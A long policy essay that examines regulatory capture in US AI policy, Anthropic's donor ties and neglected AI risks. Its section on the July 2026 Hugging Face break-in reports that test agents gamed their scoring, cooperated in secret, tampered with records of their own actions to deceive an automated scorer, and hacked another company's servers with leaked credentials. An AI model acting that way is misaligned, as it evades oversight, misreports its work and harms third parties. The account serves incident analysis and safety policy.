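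Candidates of both parties campaigned mainly on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, so the election result is not evidence of support for the network's priorities. The new Congress may therefore regulate AI without addressing the danger of losing control of it. Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

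## Whether donors and companies captured the policy

Critics as different as Senator Ted Cruz and the AI researcher Deborah Raji have suspected the AI safety network or its allied companies of steering policy for private benefit. They rely mostly on evidence of who paid whom, which isn't enough to show capture. By a stricter test, the case that donors or companies captured the 2022 chip controls and the 2023 reporting rules is weak. The case is stronger for Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell better chips to China, because Nvidia gained from the decision and had direct access to the officials who made it. The network's largest donor has a serious conflict of interest, but most of it developed after officials had written the two earlier policies.

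### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people see capture behind almost any regulatory failure. They reserve the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To show this, a critic needs:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong;
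- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest;
- deliberate action by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The fact that an industry benefits from a regulation does not prove that it captured the policy. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also reject as evidence an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads, because its commission could be "of great use to the railroads". The letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

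Capture can also be strong or weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Under weak capture, the special interest reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. Carpenter and Moss write mainly about industries, but they accept that activists who value safety more than the public does could also capture a regulator. This kind of capture fits a donor like Open Philanthropy better than the usual kind, which is driven by profit.

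The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested defining it by the laws Congress has passed, so that capture means shifting policy away from a statute's purpose. This standard is practical, although old statutes contain little about AI.

People who lose a policy fight also tend to call the result capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of 41 Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents, found that groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether it was captured, even when they shared a definition of capture. Groups that had missed their goals were more likely to say it was captured.

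### Money, information and shared culture

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes several ways an industry can get what it wants from regulators. The most familiar is money. An agency may depend on the industry for its budget, legislators may want donations, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs later.

Companies can also capture policy through information, because an agency may rely on facts from them that it cannot check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this to AI, where officials who recognise their own ignorance turn to large technology companies with a stake in the answer. The R Street Institute argues that alarm about a new technology gives industry lobbyists and experts more opportunities to skew the rules.

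Kwak contributes the idea of "cultural capture", in which officials adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. He also describes a bank regulator who told a bank executive "I'm one of you" after the executive mistook the regulator for a member of the new consumer protection agency's team.

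Cultural capture is the most plausible form of capture by the AI safety network, whose members often worked together before some of them entered government. It is also the hardest form to prove, because officials always have several reasons for a decision. Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that he could not easily isolate the effect of social ties. Shared culture can also favour groups other than industry. People who join an environmental agency usually want to protect the environment, and critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of serving environmental groups. A testing institute that hires AI safety researchers could face a similar accusation.

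### What policy experts said in 2024

The best study of capture in American AI policy is a set of 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, including a few people in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. These came up most often:

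| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby at private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies supply money or computing power that shapes research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about models or publicise only good examples |
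| Status | 7 | Officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor coverage and events or befriend journalists |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that regulation would be weak or never come. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars.

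The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even experts did not agree on what the public interest was. The counts are rough because the sample was small and not random, and interviewees may have picked channels from the table that they would not have named unprompted.

The study covers influence by companies but not by donors. Wei was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. Open Philanthropy was by then a RAND donor. None of this discredits the findings, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that other special interests can influence policy. But no comparable study covers the influence of the AI safety network.

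### Who gained from the chip controls and the reporting rules

The two policies had quite different winners and losers.

| | Chip controls, 2022 | Reporting rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | American AI developers, whose Chinese rivals could buy fewer good chips; Chinese chip designers, who faced less foreign competition | Officials who wanted information; experts in testing and security |
| Lost | Nvidia and American makers of chip equipment; Chinese buyers, including harmless ones | The few developers near the threshold, which had to report their plans and test results |

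For chips, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides a standard for judging the public interest. Under the act, officials should restrict exports that would significantly help another country's military and harm American security, but only as far as necessary and after considering the cost to the economy. The 2022 controls broadly fit that purpose, though a critic could argue that banning sales to every civilian buyer in China went further than necessary.

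Even so, the critic would have to show that a special interest caused the excess. The regulated industry lost sales. Anthropic stood to gain from weaker Chinese competition, and its chief executive has since argued for strict controls. But in October 2022 the company had not yet released a commercial product, and officials' accounts of the rule do not mention it lobbying. Open Philanthropy made the grant that launched CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have done so to help the company. The timing does not rule out that motive for its August 2021 grant. But CSET's published plan would have let Chinese civilian buyers keep their access to chips, which would have helped Anthropic less than the government's rule did.

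It is harder to tell whether companies captured the reporting rules. One of Wei's interviewees said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. The leading developers had already promised the White House similar tests in July 2023. But the threshold exempted nearly all their smaller competitors, and a company trying to block new entrants would want the rules to cover them.

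The order does resemble what Wei's interviewees feared in another respect. RAND's witness had wanted binding requirements, but the White House settled for reports by the companies, which favoured industry. There is no public evidence that companies asked for this change, and the order's weak legal basis explains it well enough. Weak capture by developers is therefore possible, but it would have made the rules milder, whereas Cruz accused the companies and their allies of helping to impose them.

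### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. He also attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, he told The New York Times that "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety" (Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He has said publicly that he worries Anthropic and AI in general are moving too fast for society to control.

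In 2025 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved about $500 million of their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. For those shares, this kept his 2023 promise to put returns into philanthropy, and he can no longer profit from them personally. But it gave the nonprofit a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Bass (2026), a commentator hostile to Anthropic, claims that the shares were worth more than $7.7 billion by September 2026 and made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Those figures are unconfirmed, but if they are right, a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation $770 million, more than seven times what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in its three largest grants.

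Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also have personal ties. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that Anthropic later hired him. When Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017, before Anthropic was founded, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Christiano later helped to shape both government testing institutes.

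Open Philanthropy has denied that money motivates it, its funders or its grantees. The dates support this for its early work. The denial is less reassuring about the present, because a grantee might soften its criticism of Anthropic without anyone at the foundation asking it to. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) made a related complaint about groups that warn the public about AI. Bass goes further, saying that METR, the nonprofit whose staff examine Anthropic's models from inside the company, is "on Anthropic's payroll". That does not follow even if the foundation's money reaches METR, because a grant from a shareholder is not a payment from the company. Such a grant would still be a reason for METR to name its donors in each report on Anthropic.

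Financial motives therefore explain little of what Open Philanthropy funded before 2023. It plainly wanted to influence policy, but to advance a cause. To call this capture, a critic would have to show that officials gave catastrophic risk more weight than the public interest required and that the donor's money led them to do so, but nobody has yet shown either.

### Too close to the companies?

Some people who share the network's fears make the opposite accusation, that it is too close to the AI industry. Williams (2026) argues this in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* and wants "humanists" to lead instead. On the day of Anthropic's share sale, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September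 over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

Anthropic replied that it wants companies to compete on safety and that it has kept to that aim. But most of its early employees came from the safety community, so Kwak's three mechanisms could all work in its favour. A researcher may find it hard to oppose a company run by friends, and harder still if a job there is the most prestigious one in the field.

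Bass and Williams both object to the network's tie with Anthropic, but for different reasons. Bass thinks that donors' shares in the company make the network warn more loudly about danger, because fear attracts attention and regulation that Anthropic can use, while Williams thinks that closeness to the company makes the movement too weak to stop AI companies. Both accusations would be weaker if the foundation's grantees supported policies that would hurt Anthropic in particular, such as a ban on training larger models, as readily as they support other rules. The public split over the share sale suggests that at least part of the network will oppose the company.

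### Chipmakers and the president's advisers

The same test applies to the network's opponents, who have had better access to the White House since January 2025. In a podcast interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recalled that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses Nvidia's exports, had told him to call whenever he needed access to the president or the administration. Huang said that officials were available "every single time I called", according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, helped to negotiate a deal that let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if the Treasury received 25 per cent of the revenue.

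This meets the third part of the test much better than the 2022 controls do, since the company that benefited had direct contact with the officials in charge. Nvidia's influence on the decision is *probable*. It is less clear whether the sales went against the public interest. Supporters say that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is close to the reason CSET gave in 2021 for allowing civilian sales. But the H200 is far more powerful than anything the 2022 rule allowed, and taking a share of the revenue does nothing to limit the chip's military use. The decision looks more like capture than either Biden policy does, but it doesn't quite meet the test.

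In 2026 Trump appointed a new President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, counts one scientist among the council's first 13 members and describes the rest as technology executives and venture capitalists. They include Huang, Marc Andreessen of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Safra Catz of Oracle, who had also sat on Eric Schmidt's commission. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such bodies to have a fair balance of viewpoints, which this council does not appear to have.

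An unbalanced council gives an industry an opportunity to influence policy, but capture also requires a change in policy. The closest example is the June 2026 order on testing frontier models. Sacks was co-chairing the council when he reportedly got the order's review period shortened. An earlier financial disclosure had listed at least 449 investments in AI by Sacks and his firm. The shorter review suited developers better than testers, but a long delay also harms the public when a model can help repair software. The order is therefore at most a possible case of weak capture.

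### Election spending

Andreessen gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Parts of the AI industry therefore paid to elect legislators with opposing views on regulation.

The industry's groups did poorly in November, and the new Congress has not yet met, so there is no policy shift to test. But spending can have an effect before anyone votes. One of Wei's interviewees said many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of such spending, researchers have no vote to examine. A legislator who wants to loosen the rules could also drop a bill for fear of Anthropic's money.

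### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A Senate form that names only the organization paying a fellow should also name that organization's main donors and their large holdings in companies the fellow's work might affect. Most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and disclosure does little about beliefs that officials and experts already share. But it would let a senator see that advice about Anthropic came indirectly from one of its shareholders.

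Recusal, in which people with a conflict of interest stay out of a decision, works best for interests that someone can list, such as shares or a board seat. Jason Matheny gave up his role as an Anthropic trustee only after Biden had signed the order that RAND helped with, and an earlier recusal would have had little downside. Recusal is harder to apply to friendships and past jobs, because the field is so small that strict rules could exclude most of the qualified people. Wei and colleagues also heard that government ethics offices know too little about AI companies to review conflicts properly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* recommends binding rules for contacts between government and industry, based on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Such rules would cover Huang's telephone calls but not a company shareholder's funding of a think tank.

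Publicly paid experts would help most with capture by information, because they could check what companies and donors tell the government. A cohort of Horizon fellows costs a few million dollars a year, which Congress could easily provide. Public money would make experts independent of donors but not of politicians, as the staff of the American testing institute found when the White House tightened its control. The government would also still recruit from the same small field, so the experts would still share a culture.

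More varied funding may be the hardest remedy to achieve, even though far more money is coming. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the price of the first public sale. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund, and many employees will be able to give away shares from spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls Coefficient Giving the biggest player at present, so these donors could end its dominance. They may also have different priorities, from global health to animal welfare. But their wealth would come from the same company. Foundations could reduce this problem by selling donated shares as soon as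 they are allowed to and investing the money outside AI, so that their grantees' budgets no longer depended on Anthropic's share price.

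## Risks that received less attention

The AI safety community and its rivals in Washington warned officials about a few dangers, chiefly Chinese access to computing power, biological weapons and, later, cyberattacks. Critics say this focus pushed other risks aside. Their most common complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI already causes, has weak evidence behind it. They have a stronger case that the unreliability of AI in military use was neglected. Officials also paid little attention to accidents inside AI companies until one in July 2026 turned into an attack on another company.

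### Present harms

Deborah Raji feared in 2023 that a focus on human extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a similar claim on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so the groups saw different content in the same tone.

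The items about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The items did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

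These results provide little evidence about officials. A newspaper reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a Senate office with one AI adviser has to decide which bill that person works on first. Officials may also hear from the same advisers for years, while the participants read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

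President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs before it mentions national security. Five of its eight principles concern workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The order therefore covered present harms, though the reports it required from frontier developers dealt with catastrophic ones.

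Governments later paid less attention to AI's present harms. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) still told the American testing institute to consider discrimination and privacy where appropriate. British ministers ruled out work on bias in February 2025, and Trump's 2026 order called only for cyber tests. Those governments had their own political reasons for dropping the subject. The expert network may have made this easier by presenting AI as a security problem, but nothing on record shows that it asked for the change.

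### Unreliable AI in military use

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of replacing established safety engineering with something weaker. Their model is the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr wanted engineers to estimate how often a system will fail and how much harm it will do, and society, through its representatives and regulators, to decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

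Engineers then need a target for each system. One common scale, the safety integrity level, measures how often a safety function fails when somebody needs it:

| Level | Failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 per cent |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 per cent |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 per cent |

Such targets take many trials to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, a tester needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000.

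Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers kept the vocabulary of this field but changed its meaning, which they call "safety revisionism". A safety case, for example, is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. They object that AI companies use the term for claims that specify no number or setting, such as a model "not causing large-scale catastrophe". They also doubt that tests of general ability can show whether a model is fit to identify military targets. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify particular aircraft designs against particular requirements.

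Khlaaf and Myers West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department created to decide how to evaluate models like those behind chatbots. By their account, it chose capability tests over traditional safety methods, and the department followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite reports that Israel's army used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, even though they were known to handle Arabic poorly.

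Civilian AI policy left a gap on military uses. Biden's executive order excluded AI in national security systems from its red-team testing guidelines and left military and intelligence uses to a later memorandum. A 2023 British government assessment of AI risks also excluded military uses.

Alignment researchers have a good answer to part of the criticism. Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and Navaie points out that such a number depends on records of past failures, known ways of failing and systems that behave stably. Nobody has these for estimating the chance that a future model will escape human control. Navaie would instead require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe. Some AI governance researchers do want thresholds. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal, taken from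 nuclear regulation, that developers show that certain risks are below limits set in advance.

That answer works for speculative dangers but not for a translation tool, whose errors an army can count before using it. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a general test is a poor substitute for such uses. They are less convincing about who is to blame. Eric Schmidt's commission pressed for faster military adoption much harder than most of the AI safety community did, and it also asked for better reliability testing. Anthropic refused to let Claude run autonomous weapons partly because the model was too unreliable. The Defense Department's 2025 testing guidebook suggests that the older methods had not disappeared.

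### Biological and cyber risk

Policy documents of 2023 and 2024 put the main threats in different orders. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, written before the Bletchley summit, explicitly ranked them. The two American texts only listed examples, so their order is a weaker sign of priority.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of human control |
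|---|---|---|---|
| British assessment, 2023 | Among the digital risks ranked most likely and most harmful | Part of "weapon instruction", last of six listed risks | Not listed |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Second example of a dangerous ability | In the first example, with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Third example |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | First subject for tests | Second | Fourth, as "system autonomy" |

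The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* says that the British assessment drew partly on intelligence, and mentions a companion paper that, unlike the assessment, covered loss of control. The assessment predicted that the need for physical supplies would hold back terrorists who used AI to plan sophisticated physical attacks. Biden's order, by contrast, had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Its cybersecurity section was partly about defence, and told two departments to try using AI to find flaws in government software.

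Differences like these can arise even when everyone has the facts right. Suppose one kind of attack has a 50 per cent chance each year of killing ten people, and another has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing a million. The first is 5,000 times as likely, but it kills an average of five people a year, compared with 100 for the second. A government that ranks threats by likelihood will put cyberattacks first, while one that ranks them by the worst case may put biological attacks first.

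### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks. Some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the next five days for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

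OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them with software, and about 1,200 of them did so. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

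One agent found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents targeted the company to look for other ExploitGym records that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July they uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers release unrelated files, and then gained the ability to run their own code on those servers. About 700 agents took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

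Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had been running without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main driver was a research prototype never intended for release.

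The British ranking of digital risks above physical ones looks sound after this attack and the flaws that Claude Mythos found in April. The same assessment judged that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. July's attack came after that period, so it does not disprove the forecast, but it shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated.

Warnings about accidents held up better than warnings about misuse. Officials had mostly pictured people using AI to carry out cyberattacks, but nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The 2024 memorandum did say that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". In Britain, more than 50 experts had contributed to *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a study by Janjeva, Harris and colleagues. Most of them thought unintended harms got too little attention compared with the hostile threats security agencies were used to, according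 to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*.

The AI safety community's distinctive fear, that AI might evade human control, partly came true. The agents cooperated in secret, and some tampered with the records of their own actions. But in every case where the investigators saw an agent explain the tampering, it was trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The agents' goal was to pass a test rather than to gain power. One investigator still called the attack a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

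It is still unclear whether the warning about AI-assisted biological attacks was right. There is no public evidence of such an attack, but experts expect them to be rare, so a few years without one is only weak evidence about the risk.

### What the nuclear analogy reveals and hides

Many writers on AI policy draw lessons from nuclear history, and this affects which risks they notice. Hatz reviewed 43 such works and sorted them into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

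Hatz finds the nuclear analogy useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and gives examples of failure. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it would have preserved American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason, which is a problem for anyone hoping to combine the chip controls with a treaty. Nuclear history also inspired the idea of controlling chips as governments control uranium.

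Comparing AI to nuclear technology can hide important differences. Inspectors can detect radioactive material more easily than chips, and thieves can copy a trained model, unlike uranium. AI also has uses across the economy, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced wide agreement about its dangers.

Hatz's favourable verdict on the nuclear analogy depends partly on which works the review included. The review excluded works that discussed the analogy without closely examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, so a short article calling the analogy useless would not have qualified.

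Which nuclear example a writer uses matters as much as the choice of analogy. A writer who thinks of warheads will look for rival states and stolen secrets, while one who thinks of reactors will look for poor maintenance, ignored alarms and unreported near misses, which are closer to what went wrong at OpenAI. Hatz describes the work on domestic safety, much of it based on nuclear power and aviation, as relatively new.

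### Why shared errors are hard to notice

Five experts who reach the same estimate separately give an official much more information than five who read it on the same forum, but the official may not be able to tell the two groups apart. The AI safety community is prone to this problem because its members share donors and forums. Someone who doubts a common assumption may also have trouble getting funding to test it. The community does sometimes publish results that count against its warnings, as it did with the laboratory trial of novices.

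Secrecy makes errors harder to correct. Khlaaf and Myers West note that companies conceal how they build their models and armed forces classify how they use them. Since June 2026, the government's main tests of frontier models have also been classified. Even the OpenAI staff running the test did not know about the attack while it was happening.

Navaie's 2026 proposal for research norms addresses some of this by having researchers publish their failures, name their funders, and disclose any special access to models. A separate team would try to find faults in major safety claims. Researchers could withhold dangerous details only if a committee with at least one outside expert approved, logged the decision publicly, and set a date or condition for reviewing it. Spot audits and checks assigned by lottery would discourage people from merely filling in forms.

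The rule on outside checks is the most valuable part of the proposed code, since Navaie's pilot found no such checks in ten alignment papers. In a separate trial on eight papers, scorers applying the code agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This shows that people can apply the code consistently, but not that it would catch mistakes. The proposal defines independence too narrowly for this field, because a separate team could meet the definition while relying on the same donor and sharing the same assumptions. A funder could fix this by paying sceptics from ordinary safety engineering to do some of the checks.

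METR made a second proposal after the Hugging Face attack, calling for independent investigators to find the root causes of such incidents. The investigators would have the power to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The July inquiry was much more limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, but the inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they said they had noted any important removals. They took no payment from the company.

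METR's proposal is easier to act on than a general code because it starts from a known event, so investigators can compare what people believed with what happened. But METR belongs to the same small network, and a company that has had an accident can still refuse to let investigators in. A public body with legal powers, like the ones that investigate air crashes, would be able to force companies to let investigators in, and could rely less on that network if it hired engineers from outside AI.
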